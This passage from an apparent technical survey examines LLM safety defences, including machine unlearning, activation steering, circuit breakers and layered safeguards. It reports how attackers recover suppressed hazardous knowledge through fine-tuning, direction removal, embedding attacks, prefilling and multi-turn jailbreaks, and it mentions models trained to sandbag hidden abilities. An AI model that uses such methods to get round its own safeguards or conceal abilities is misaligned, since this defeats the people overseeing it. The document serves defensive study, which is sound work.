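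*D*_r is the retain set, *u* is a random direction chosen once, and *c* sets how far the activations must move along *u*. On hazardous text, the later layers receive the same meaningless signal at every token and can't compute a sensible answer from it. The second term penalises any change to the activations on retain-set text.

All four losses measure outputs or activations, not whether the knowledge is still in the weights, so training can succeed through any change that blocks the knowledge, including a superficial one.

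### Recovering some facts by training on others

Hostile fine-tuning is an ambiguous test of unlearning because it can teach the model the material again. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by using facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unconnected events. They make the model unlearn all the facts, retrain it on four-fifths of them and test it on the remaining fifth. Retraining cannot teach the model the test facts, but it may undo whatever was hiding them.

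They applied gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers mainly to Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for the test. Unlearning used plain text, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so the model could not succeed just by repeating a sentence. They measured

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{test accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{test accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

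For facts learned in pretraining, the attack recovered at least 88% of the original score with every method. This slightly overstates the attack's success, because guessing alone would score 25%, but most of the knowledge was still there. If the original score was 70%, recovering 88% of it would mean a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the margin above guessing.

Deeb and Roger tested whether the retain loss had made the unlearning methods less effective. They strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, about the level of guessing, but retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates. A developer could therefore badly damage a model's general performance without removing the hazardous facts.

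Results differed for facts added by fine-tuning. On invented birthdays that the model had learned in a brief fine-tuning run, the recovery rate was under 35% for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers, but it stayed high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. They tried only one such dataset, but the result suggests that a method could cleanly remove the facts in TOFU, which also come from fine-tuning, and still fail on knowledge from pretraining.

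They also built a case in which they knew the facts were only hidden. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the untouched first half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%, so the test detects hidden knowledge at least in this arrangement. But it can't prove that facts were removed, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the others.

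Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, where they attacked unlearned models in several ways. They compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with DPO, which they used to train the model to refuse questions on the same hazardous topics. All three methods cut Zephyr 7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to between 27.9% and 29.9%. Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set then raised accuracy to 61.6% for RMU, 57.0% for DPO and 52.7% for NPO. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully.

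In their most informative test, they left the weights unchanged and removed certain directions from the activations as the model ran. This restored the RMU model to 64.7%, slightly above the original model. The knowledge must still have been in the weights, and RMU had only kept it from reaching the output. The linear probes in Li, Pan and colleagues' original tests of RMU did not detect it because they read activations that RMU had already scrambled.

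NPO was the hardest to undo, recovering to 45.1% in the same test, compared with 50.7% for DPO. But it also reduced MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%. RMU had the smallest loss, one point, but was the easiest to undo. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field to the middle of 2026 in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and concluded that none of the families of methods they reviewed makes a model equivalent to one trained without the forget set.

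### Inhibitors over intact knowledge

One explanation is that unlearning adds inhibitors, which suppress an answer but leave the weights that produce it mostly unchanged. Suppose some weights add 6 to the score of a hazardous answer and others subtract 1, for a total of 5. Unlearning can bring the total to 0 by reducing the amount added from 6 to 1, or by increasing the amount subtracted from 1 to 6. The model's output is the same in both cases. But if later training disrupts the inhibitors, the answer returns only in the second case, because the weights that produce it are still intact.

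To tell support from opposition, researchers estimate each weight's contribution to an answer *y*:

$$A_i = \theta_i\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

This approximates how far the answer's log-probability would fall if weight *i* were zero. A positive value means that the weight supports the answer, and a negative one that it works against it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) uses a similar score for neurons, the units whose values make up the activations, and adds a penalty to an ordinary unlearning loss:

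$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}^-}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big\|A_i^{\,t-1}-A_i^{\,t}\big\|_2$$

The set 𝓘⁻ contains the neurons with negative scores, and *t* counts training steps. The method, called SSIUU, uses the penalty to discourage unlearning from strengthening these neurons. The penalty is not meant to weaken them, because their existing inhibition may be part of how the model handles language.

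Li, Li and colleagues restrict the weight updates directly. Their method, FDCU, multiplies the usual unlearning update by two masks:

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{1}{1+\alpha f}\odot\frac{1}{1+\beta h}\odot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}}$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication is done separately for each weight. The left-hand mask protects general ability because *f* is high for weights that matter to the retain set. *h* is 1 for a weight that does not support the hazardous answer and 0 for one that does, so the right-hand mask concentrates the updates on weights that produce the answer and limits changes to potential inhibitors. The paper describes the potential inhibitors as frozen, but at its recommended setting of *β* = 20 they still receive 1/21 of the update, or about 5%.

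The team then retrained the unlearned models on 20% of the forget set. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, as percentages of WMDP questions answered correctly.

| Method | Biology, before retraining | Biology, after | Cybersecurity, before retraining | Cybersecurity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 37.6 | 52.4 | 35.4 | 59.6 |
| SSIUU | 33.5 | 35.2 | 33.2 | 35.6 |
| CIR | 32.4 | 33.4 | 27.9 | 27.1 |
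| FDCU | 31.9 | 32.5 | 27.3 | 27.4 |

FDCU's scores hardly changed, whereas gradient ascent lost most of its effect. But FDCU had little or no advantage over CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), which removes the components that hazardous text shares with general text before computing each update, and which has no mask against inhibitors. FDCU used CIR's loss in this experiment. Across three models and two subjects, the two methods' scores were within one percentage point of each other after retraining, and CIR did better in one of the six comparisons. Most of the resistance to retraining therefore seems to come from the loss they share.

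The inhibitor mask made a bigger difference in a separate experiment on refusing harmful requests, in which FDCU used gradient ascent on Qwen2.5 3B. Retraining lowered the refusal rate from 91.0% to 88.6% with the mask and from 90.5% to 81.2% without it. With a random mask, the rate started lower, at 82.1%, but fell only 2.5 points, so part of the stability may come from restricting the updates, whichever weights the mask selects.

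The retraining was also light, with three passes over the data that trained only small add-on matrices (a technique called LoRA) instead of all the weights. The abstract calls the fine-tuning benign, but the retraining text came from the forget set and could have taught the models some answers again. The WMDP results also leave out the models before unlearning, so the share of lost knowledge that returned is unknown. The inhibitor hypothesis explains why shallow unlearning fails, and FDCU is consistent with it. A stronger test would retrain all the weights for longer, on facts chosen the way Deeb and Roger chose theirs.

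### Refusal-style training relearns faster

If unlearning often hides knowledge rather than removing it, it might be no better than teaching the model to decline. Yoon and colleagues compared the two approaches on TOFU, using four methods to make a Llama 2 7B model forget the names of ten fictitious authors. Two were the unlearning methods gradient ascent and NPO. The other two trained the model to say it did not know, either through supervised examples or through DPO with the true answer as the dispreferred reply. They then fine-tuned each model on questions of the same form about different authors.

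The refusal-trained models stopped giving the names sooner, but recovered nearly all of them within a few steps of fine-tuning. Some names also returned after gradient ascent and NPO, but at consistently lower rates. A developer who looked only at how quickly the names disappeared would have picked the weaker methods. The results cover ten authors whose names the model had learned through fine-tuning, the case where Deeb and Roger found unlearning easiest.

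Łucki and colleagues' tests on knowledge from pretraining only partly match the TOFU results. Models unlearned with NPO again recovered less knowledge than models trained to refuse with DPO, but models unlearned with RMU recovered more. Methods based on gradient ascent therefore seem to make knowledge somewhat harder to recover than refusal training does, but not all unlearning methods do.

Many of TOFU's questions about names have the same form, and their answers begin with the same phrase, "The full name of the author is …". Yoon and colleagues also found that gradient ascent suppressed this phrase more than the name that followed. When they supplied the phrase, the unlearned model completed it with the forgotten name about 90% of the time. Qi and colleagues showed that refusal tuning has the same weakness when it changes only the opening of a reply.

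This also explains which fine-tuning data revived the names. After one run of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on other questions about the same ten authors recovered none of the names, while fine-tuning on name questions about different authors recovered up to 80%. The form of the questions mattered more than their subject, so a company that screens customers' fine-tuning data by topic could miss data that revives the names. Rewording the forget questions in many ways before unlearning removed most of the problem. With the varied set, supplying the stock phrase yielded the name 30% of the time after 25 unlearning steps, and never at later checkpoints.

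### Why the tests can mislead

All of these conclusions rest on tests that could be faulty. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that current tests can make unlearning look more or less effective than it is.

A test understates how well unlearning worked if it gives the model the knowledge it is meant to detect. One team turned TOFU into multiple-choice questions and trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on the questions about some of its fictional authors. The model's accuracy also rose on the other authors, whom it couldn't have known about, so it must have picked up patterns in how the questions were written. An evaluator could easily mistake such a gain for recovered memory. Yoon and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring the model to write out the exact name. Deeb and Roger checked for it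 by retraining a model that had never learned the birthdays. That model's best score was 31.2%, a little above guessing and far too low to explain their main results.

Feng and colleagues raise the same worry about prompts found by automated search. A 100-token prompt can carry about 1,500 bits of information, and they estimate that the answers Łucki and colleagues recovered in this way amount to about 1,430 bits, so the prompt could in principle contain them. But the search used only six questions, and it is hard to see how the prompt could hold answers to more than a thousand others. In their own demonstration, Feng and colleagues optimised a prompt on a copy of a small model that had been trained on the test questions. The prompt raised the original model's biology score from 39.9% to 53.8%. Answers may have leaked into the prompt, but the original model had never undergone unlearning,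 so the prompt may just have drawn out knowledge the model already had.

The answer format makes a larger difference. With one optimised prompt, the RMU model scored 53.9% when the tester compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3% when the model had to write an answer. An evaluator could therefore report that the attack recovered most of the knowledge or almost none of it. The letter score is better evidence of what the weights contain, while the written score is closer to what a user would get from the model with that prompt.

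Unlearning looks more effective than it is when the evaluator tries too few attacks or chooses an unsuitable format. Feng and colleagues found that models tended to relearn from fewer examples when the new data had the same format as the unlearning data. An evaluator who doesn't know the original format could therefore see little recovery and conclude that the knowledge is gone. The answer format can also change how methods rank. In a test that searched for short prompts, both RMU and NPO made it harder to get the right letter, but when the model had to write out the answer, NPO made it easier than before unlearning.

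These criticisms undermine claims of success based on one format and one kind of attack, but they do not show that the failed methods worked. Feng and colleagues say five retain-set examples brought RMU back to 62.4%, whereas Łucki and colleagues list that figure under five forget-set examples. The retain-set figure that Łucki and colleagues report, 61.6% from ten examples, is nearly as high, and ten examples could hardly teach a model hundreds of answers.

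### What removal adds to a stack

Removal limits what a model can reveal when its refusal fails. If Kuo and colleagues' abliterated model had never learned the hazardous material, it would still have complied with requests for it but could have provided little information.

The size of this benefit depends on whether the knowledge is absent or suppressed. Removing directions from the activations undoes both refusal and RMU, so the two layers would not fail independently against an attacker who has the weights. Filtering leaves no hidden knowledge for this attack to expose, so the attacker must instead find hazardous text and train the model on it. Unlearning may add more protection against users who can only write prompts, as the score of 26.3% for written answers suggests. But Deeb and Roger point to earlier work in which people broke RMU with handwritten prompts after automated searches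 had failed.

Removal also works better for facts than for skills. Writing malicious software or threatening letters uses the same skills as ordinary tasks that the developer wants the model to keep doing. Skill removal is also harder to test, because Deeb and Roger's method needs separate facts and does not apply to a general ability such as coding.

Removing knowledge also cannot stop a model from using information in the prompt, because this requires only the general reading and reasoning abilities that developers deliberately keep. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. RMU might do better because it scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, including text in the prompt, but that protection would come from disrupting the computation rather than from a lack of knowledge.

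## Representation engineering: acting on activations

RMU changes activations to suppress one body of knowledge. Other methods use activations to control behaviour more broadly, for example by making a model refuse or by stopping it partway through a harmful answer. Some adjust the activations each time the model runs, without changing the weights, while others train the weights so that the model computes different activations.

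### Finding and using a direction

To find the direction for a property such as harmfulness, researchers collect a set of prompts *P* that have the property and a set *N* that lack it. They run both sets through the model, record the activations *h*(*x*) at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} h(x)$$

They then steer the model by replacing *h* with *h* + *αv* while it runs. The number *α* sets the strength, and a negative *α* pushes the activations away from the property.

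This example uses two dimensions, though real activations have thousands. Suppose two harmful prompts produce the activations (4, 2) and (6, 4), and two harmless ones produce (1, 0) and (3, −2). The averages are (5, 3) and (2, −1), and subtracting the second from the first gives *v* = (3, 4). Adding *v* to the harmless activation (1, 0) gives (4, 4), which is close to the harmful activations, so a model that refuses harmful prompts would probably refuse this one too. Adding *αv* with *α* = 0.5 gives (2.5, 2), halfway between (1, 0) and (4, 4).

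Removing a direction is slightly different because the amount subtracted depends on the activation. Dividing *v* by its length, 5, gives the unit vector *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful activation (6, 4) contains 6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 6.8 units of *u*. Subtracting 6.8*u* leaves (1.92, −1.44), which has no component along *u* and is otherwise unchanged. Arditi and colleagues used this operation to switch off refusal.

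*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises several variations on the recipe. Activation addition uses a single pair of prompts and adds the result at one token. Contrastive activation addition averages over many pairs and adds the result at every token the model generates. Inference-time intervention works on individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. Another method replaces the average with the first principal component, the direction along which the pairs' differences vary most.

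The subtraction picks up every difference between the two sets, including irrelevant ones. If the first number in the example tracked harmfulness and the second tracked prompt length, *v* = (3, 4) would point more towards length than towards harm. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared words and answer format among the differences that can contaminate a direction. Careful pairing reduces the problem. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) builds each pair from one question with two different answers attached. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) also randomises which answer is labelled A, because the direction might otherwise encode the letter.

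### Steering while the model runs

A developer can adjust steering at any time. But steering at a fixed strength affects harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so newer methods vary the strength from one input to the next. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are percentages, averaged over seven kinds of attack and two tests of over-refusal.

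| Method | How it decides when to act | Attack prompts blocked | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 38.1 | 5.6 |
| CAST | Steers only if the input matches a separate "condition" direction | 63.4 | 5.0 |
| InferAligner | Uses a gate to apply directions taken from another, aligned model | 71.9 | 19.5 |
| AdaSteer | Sets the strength from the input's position along two directions | 91.9 | 2.1 |
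| TERM | Monitors attention and uses no direction | 97.0 | 1.4 |

CAST and InferAligner blocked none of the prompts that hid a request in a cipher, perhaps because a direction taken from plain requests does not match disguised requests. The same method of finding a direction can also work well on one model and badly on another. Surgical, Wang and colleagues' method for removing a "false refusal" direction, reduced over-refusal on Gemma 2 from 13.7% to 9.4% but raised it on Llama 3.1 from 5.6% to 17.6%.

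TERM avoids having to find a direction. As a model processes a token, each attention head distributes weights *p*₁, …, *p*_K, which add up to 1, over the current and earlier tokens. TERM measures how evenly the head spreads them:

$$H(p) = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\log p_i$$

The result is 0 if all the weight falls on one token and 1 if every token gets the same weight. TERM averages this quantity over the heads of one layer and a short run of recent tokens to obtain *H*ₜ. It then subtracts *H*_base, the same average taken near the end of the prompt, and a small margin. After adjusting for the usual size of such deviations, it converts the result into a number *η*ₜ between 0 and 1. A running average of these numbers sets a multiplier *ω*ₜ:

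$$C_t = \rho\,C_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,\eta_t, \qquad \omega_t = \mathrm{clip}(1-\beta C_t,\,-1,\,1)$$

The clip function keeps *ω*ₜ between −1 and 1. A layer normally takes in activations *h*_in, adds an update and passes on *h*_out. TERM scales that update for the most recent tokens:

$$\tilde h_{\mathrm{out}} = h_{\mathrm{in}} + \omega_t\,(h_{\mathrm{out}}-h_{\mathrm{in}})$$

At *β* = 9, the setting for Llama 3.1, a *C*ₜ of 0.05 gives a multiplier of 0.55, so the layer makes about half its usual change. A *C*ₜ of 0.2 gives −0.8, so the layer makes 80% of its usual change in the opposite direction. With this second multiplier, if the layer would have moved an activation from (2, 1) to (4, 0), TERM moves it to (0.4, 1.8).

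Dang and colleagues call this damping, but most of the protection comes from reversing a layer's update. When they stopped *ω*ₜ from going below zero, TERM blocked only 41.7% of attack prompts, barely more than the undefended model. The comparison with the prompt matters just as much for harmless requests, because without *H*_base the model refused 77.8% of them. It isn't obvious why the reversal should produce a refusal and not nonsense. Dang and colleagues found afterwards that the intervention moved activations towards the refusal direction on harmful prompts and away from it on harmless ones, but this doesn't fully explain the effect.

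On Qwen2.5 7B, TERM blocked 98.4% of attack prompts and refused 0.6% of harmless ones. On Gemma 2 9B, it blocked 89.3% and refused 6.8%. Llama generated text at 94.3% of its normal speed with TERM. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by 2.7 points on Llama and 3.8 on Qwen2.5, and barely changed on Gemma. The settings used for Llama were also the ones that gave the lowest over-refusal when the team varied them on XSTest. XSTest is one of the two over-refusal tests behind the headline figure, so that figure may be somewhat optimistic.

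The averages also hide changes in both directions. On Qwen3 14B, TERM blocked 15.9% of attack prompts that had previously succeeded, but another 8.6% began to succeed. It also caused new refusals on 6.0% of harmless prompts and removed old ones on 1.6%. On Qwen3 8B, it raised the share of blocked attacks by less than two points. Dang and colleagues leave multi-turn attacks and attacks designed to counter TERM to future work. Like all steering, TERM gives no protection once someone runs the weights without it.

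### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking trains the change into the weights, so it stays in place when someone downloads them. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They trained on a circuit breaker set of harmful text and a retain set of ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound alarming.

Training data is harder to choose when the model already refuses harmful requests. If the training text includes the request, the model's activations may reflect its tendency to refuse, and training would then disrupt the refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the requests and kept only the harmful answers, so that the model's state would resemble the one it is in after its refusal has failed. For Llama 3 8B, they also added refusals to the retain set so that training would preserve them.

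Write *h*₀ for the activations of a frozen copy of the model and *h*_θ for those of the model in training. On harmful text *x*_s and retain-set text *x*_r, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h_\theta(x_s)\cdot h_0(x_s)}{\|h_\theta(x_s)\|\,\|h_0(x_s)\|}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \big\|h_\theta(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\big\|_2$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU turns negative values into 0, so moving the activation past a right angle doesn't reduce the loss further. If the original activation is (3, 4), moving it to (4, 3) gives a cosine of 0.96 and still leaves a large loss. Moving it to (4, −3) brings the loss to 0. *L*_r penalises any movement on retain-set text.

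At step *t* of *T*, training minimises

$$\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s \;+\; \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

Training begins with all the weight on disrupting harmful text. Halfway through, the coefficient for disruption is 0.75*α* and the coefficient for preserving ordinary behaviour is 0.25*α*. By the end, both are 0.5*α*. The early steps can therefore make large changes, and the later ones increasingly repair any damage to ordinary behaviour.

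As with RMU, a harmful answer breaks down because the later layers can't use the activations they receive. Again, a low loss is not evidence that the knowledge has been removed. In the two-dimensional example, rotating every activation by 90 degrees would reduce *L*_s to 0 without losing any information.

In the original tests, the average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. The averages cover plain requests and nine kinds of attack that the method was not trained against. Llama's MT-bench score fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00. The method protected best against the kinds of harm in its training data and less well against less similar ones. Zou and colleagues also built a model called Cygnet, which added other forms of representation control and lowered the average to 0.8%, but they did not report how much each part contributed.

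### How circuit breaking fared later

Within months, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate with attacks that alter the input's embeddings. Zou and colleagues had reported 9.6% on Llama and 15.7% on Mistral for this kind of attack, so their tests had overestimated the defence. Zou and colleagues considered the attack unrealistically strong, since nobody can type an arbitrary embedding into a chat window, but someone with the model's weights can supply one.

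Longer conversations are a more practical problem, because they require no access to the model's internals. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran automated conversations that approached ten harmful goals gradually. The attacks succeeded against the circuit-broken Llama 3 in 54.2% of conversations, only slightly less often than against the original model. This figure came from an automated judge whose verdicts did not always match the team's own definition of success, so they checked five successful conversations by hand. It is not directly comparable with the original 3.8%, since the goals and the judge differed. Still, the small gap between the two models suggests that circuit breaking added little protection in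 this test.

Results also depend heavily on the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a modified version of circuit breaking and compares it with the original. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the over-refusal rate, in per cent.

| Model | Original | Circuit breaking | Zhang and colleagues' version |
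|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13.7 / 40.3 | 7.5 / 45.2 | 8.6 / 25.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1 / 13.5 | 9.3 / 37.5 | 12.2 / 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.1 / 15.1 | 16.9 / 15.6 | 17.1 / 14.8 |

Circuit breaking worked well on Mistral but hardly at all on Qwen2.5. On Llama, it cut the success rate of attacks that use the model's internals from 12.1% to 2.3%, but the success rate of other attacks fell only from 15.3% to 12.7%. The over-refusal on Mistral is far higher than the 3.4% Zou and colleagues measured on ordinary conversations from real users. Zhang and colleagues instead used harmless prompts chosen because they look dangerous.

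### Reducing over-refusal

Zhang and colleagues traced these mistaken refusals to an overlap between the activations of harmless and malicious prompts. They trained simple classifiers to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones, then applied them to harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The classifiers labelled most of these prompts malicious. Training that pushes malicious activations away from their original direction is therefore likely to disturb similar activations from harmless prompts.

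Their remedy gives less weight to the malicious examples that overlap most. They average the activations of 1,000 wrongly refused prompts to get *H*_or, then weight each malicious example *x*ᵢ in a batch by

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\cos(h_0(x_i),H_{\mathrm{or}})/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(-\cos(h_0(x_j),H_{\mathrm{or}})/\tau\big)}$$

For two examples with cosines of 0.8 and 0.2, the weights at *τ* = 1 are 0.35 and 0.65. A higher *τ* makes the weights more equal. Zhang and colleagues also put a few tokens of a harmful answer before the refusals in the retain set. Qi and colleagues used similar examples to make refusals harder to bypass, but Zhang and colleagues use them to stop the model from refusing based on the prompt alone.

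On Llama 3, the modified version refused fewer harmless prompts than the original model and resisted more attacks. Over-refusal fell from 65.2% to 39.0% on OR-Bench, which comes from the same family of data as the 1,000 prompts used in training, and from 44.4% to 24.8% on an unrelated test, but rose by one point on a third. Mistral lost more safety as its over-refusal fell. In a separate comparison, the two changes together cut its over-refusal on OR-Bench from 50.0% to 27.9% but doubled the attack success rate on HarmBench from 11.3% to 22.7%. Zhang and colleagues report that general ability fell by no more than 1.5%, but Mistral's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by 2.4 points.

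### Training against disturbed activations

Circuit breaking decides where activations on harmful text should go. Latent adversarial training instead teaches a model to behave safely when something disturbs its activations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits the model into two parts. The earlier layers *f*_θ turn a prompt *x*ᵢ into activations, and the later layers *g*_θ turn the activations into a reply. With *y*ᵢ as the safe reply, training solves

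$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner maximization searches for the disturbance *δ*ᵢ that makes the model least likely to give the safe reply. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the safe reply despite the disturbance. In the targeted version, the inner maximization searches for a disturbance that makes a particular harmful answer likely.

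The search uses projected gradient descent. Each step changes *δ*ᵢ in the direction that helps the attack, then shrinks it to length *ε* if it is longer than that. With *ε* = 2, a disturbance of (3, 4) shrinks to (1.2, 1.6). If *f*_θ only converts tokens into embeddings, the procedure is a form of continuous adversarial training. Moving the split to a later layer lets the search disturb the model's internal representation of a request directly, without having to find an input with the same effect.

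The formula describes a stronger defence than training can deliver. A gradient search may miss the worst disturbance, so the model can do well in training and still have a weakness within the permitted distance. Training also does not cover disturbances larger than *ε*, which someone with the weights can apply. A larger *ε* would cover more of them but, as with continuous adversarial training, might increase over-refusal.

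### When a request has already passed refusal

Representation engineering can still stop an answer after refusal has failed, which is the case for adding it to other defenses. Prefilling tests this directly because it bypasses the refusal. In Zou and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking reduced the success rate of prefilling on Llama 3 from 84.9% to 3.3%. The success rate of an attack that altered directions linked to refusal fell from 91.2% to 8.7%, so the protection did not depend much on the refusal mechanism.

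Later work supports this for fixed changes to activations. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studied models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. One fixed edit to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden ability in the ordinary version but −11% in a circuit-broken version, meaning performance got slightly worse. Fine-tuning the circuit-broken version recovered at most 19%. The ability was still in the weights, since the password could unlock it. The claim covers only fixed edits, because attacks that adapt to each input do break circuit breakers.

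A developer can also read the activations without changing them. Zou and colleagues trained probes to check each token of a reply and replace the reply with a refusal if any token looked harmful. The better probe reduced Llama's average attack success rate across five tests from 32.6% to 6.8%. Circuit breaking reduced it to 3.1% at the same rate of over-refusal on ordinary conversations. The attacks did not try to evade the probe, and ones that did would probably succeed more often. A probe gives the user a clear refusal, whereas a circuit-broken model may produce gibberish, but like steering, a probe is not part of the model's weights.

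Zou and colleagues suggest using circuit breakers and probes together. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results give reason to expect less protection from the combination than the separate figures imply. They trained probes that classified tokens from single-turn examples with over 99% accuracy, then applied them to the harmful replies from five successful multi-turn jailbreaks. The probes classified fewer tokens of the same reply as harmful when the model's context included more of the earlier conversation. A gradual conversation that gets past a circuit breaker is therefore likely to get past a probe trained on the same data.

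## How much protection layers can add, what they cost and how to test them

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that in this field "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A layer's worth depends on how often it fails on inputs that have already got past the other layers. A circuit breaker and a probe that both miss the same gradual conversation protect little better than either alone. Risk analysts describe this problem with James Reason's Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each layer of defence is a slice with holes, and harm gets through only where the holes in every slice line up.

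### The arithmetic of joint failure

For two layers A and B,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(A\text{ fails}) \times P(B\text{ fails}\mid A\text{ fails})$$

The second factor is B's failure rate on the harmful inputs that A missed. Developers usually measure B's failure rate on all harmful inputs instead, and the two rates are equal only if the layers fail independently.

To see how much this matters, write *p*_A and *p*_B for the two failure rates, and score each layer 1 on an input where it fails and 0 elsewhere. The covariance of the two scores is *P*(both fail) − *p*_A*p*_B. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation *ρ*, and rearranging gives the formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply to stacks of safeguards:

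$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

If two layers each fail on 10% of inputs and their failures have correlation *ρ*, the share of inputs on which both fail is 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*. That is 1% if the failures are independent, 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 10% if it is 1. At 0.5, the second layer still removes almost half the failures, but a developer who assumed independence would underestimate the remaining risk more than fivefold. The underestimate grows as layers are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten techniques with a 10% failure rate would all fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated.

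*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often safeguards that check an AI agent's proposed actions fail together. It tested a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges. On 560 actions that should have been blocked, two judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. The rules missed 13.4%, and the rules and one judge both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a case of correlated failures in software, where programs written by different AI models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

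A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to a stack. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed. Yang also added the original rules, and then a fourth judge, to each possible stack of three judges. If a request for human review counts as a miss, the rules caught 86 of the stacks' misses in total and the fourth judge caught 22. If it counts as a catch, the figures are 31 and 21. Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards, yet the rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in one unfamiliar collection, and an attacker who knew the rules could probably evade them more often.

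Layers can also fail together because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Suppose two layers each fail on 19% of easy requests and 1% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each layer then fails 10% of the time. Even if the layers fail independently on any given request, both fail on 3.61% of the easy requests and 0.01% of the hard ones, or 1.8% overall.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found a large effect of this kind. They ran the same automated attack three times against an unprotected model, and success on each request had an average correlation of 0.62 between runs. They then attacked seven safeguards separately. Excluding a guard model that blocked nearly everything, the correlations between safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, so no pair was clearly more correlated than repeated attacks on the unprotected model. Controlling for how easily each request succeeded against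 the unprotected model removed 71% of the association. Choosing a different mechanism for the second layer does not reduce this part of the correlation, because it comes from the requests.

### Separate filters and successive edits

The formula suits separate filters that check the same text. Adding an output filter doesn't change what an input filter catches, so a tester can run each one alone, record its failures and calculate the total. The formula fits less well when one safeguard rewrites the prompt, because the next safeguard receives a different input.

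Refusal tuning, unlearning and circuit breaking all change the same weights, so a method applied later can alter the failure rate of an earlier one. Suppose refusal tuning and unlearning each fail 10% of the time when used alone. If unlearning damages the refusals so they fail 30% of the time, and unlearning fails on a tenth of those cases, the stack fails 3% of the time instead of 1%. If unlearning strengthens the refusals, the stack fails less than 1% of the time. *Defenses at Odds* found effects in both directions. Data filtering comes before the other methods, so it can't overwrite them, but it changes the model that refusal tuning starts from, and refusal tuning may work differently as a result.

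The product rule still holds for a model with several edits, provided that both factors come from the finished model:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{complies}) \times P(\text{usable content}\mid\text{complies})$$

The first factor mainly reflects refusal, and the second reflects capability removal and any disruption of the output. A judge that scores willingness and content separately, like the one in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, can estimate both. Neither factor can be calculated from tests of models that received only one of the methods.

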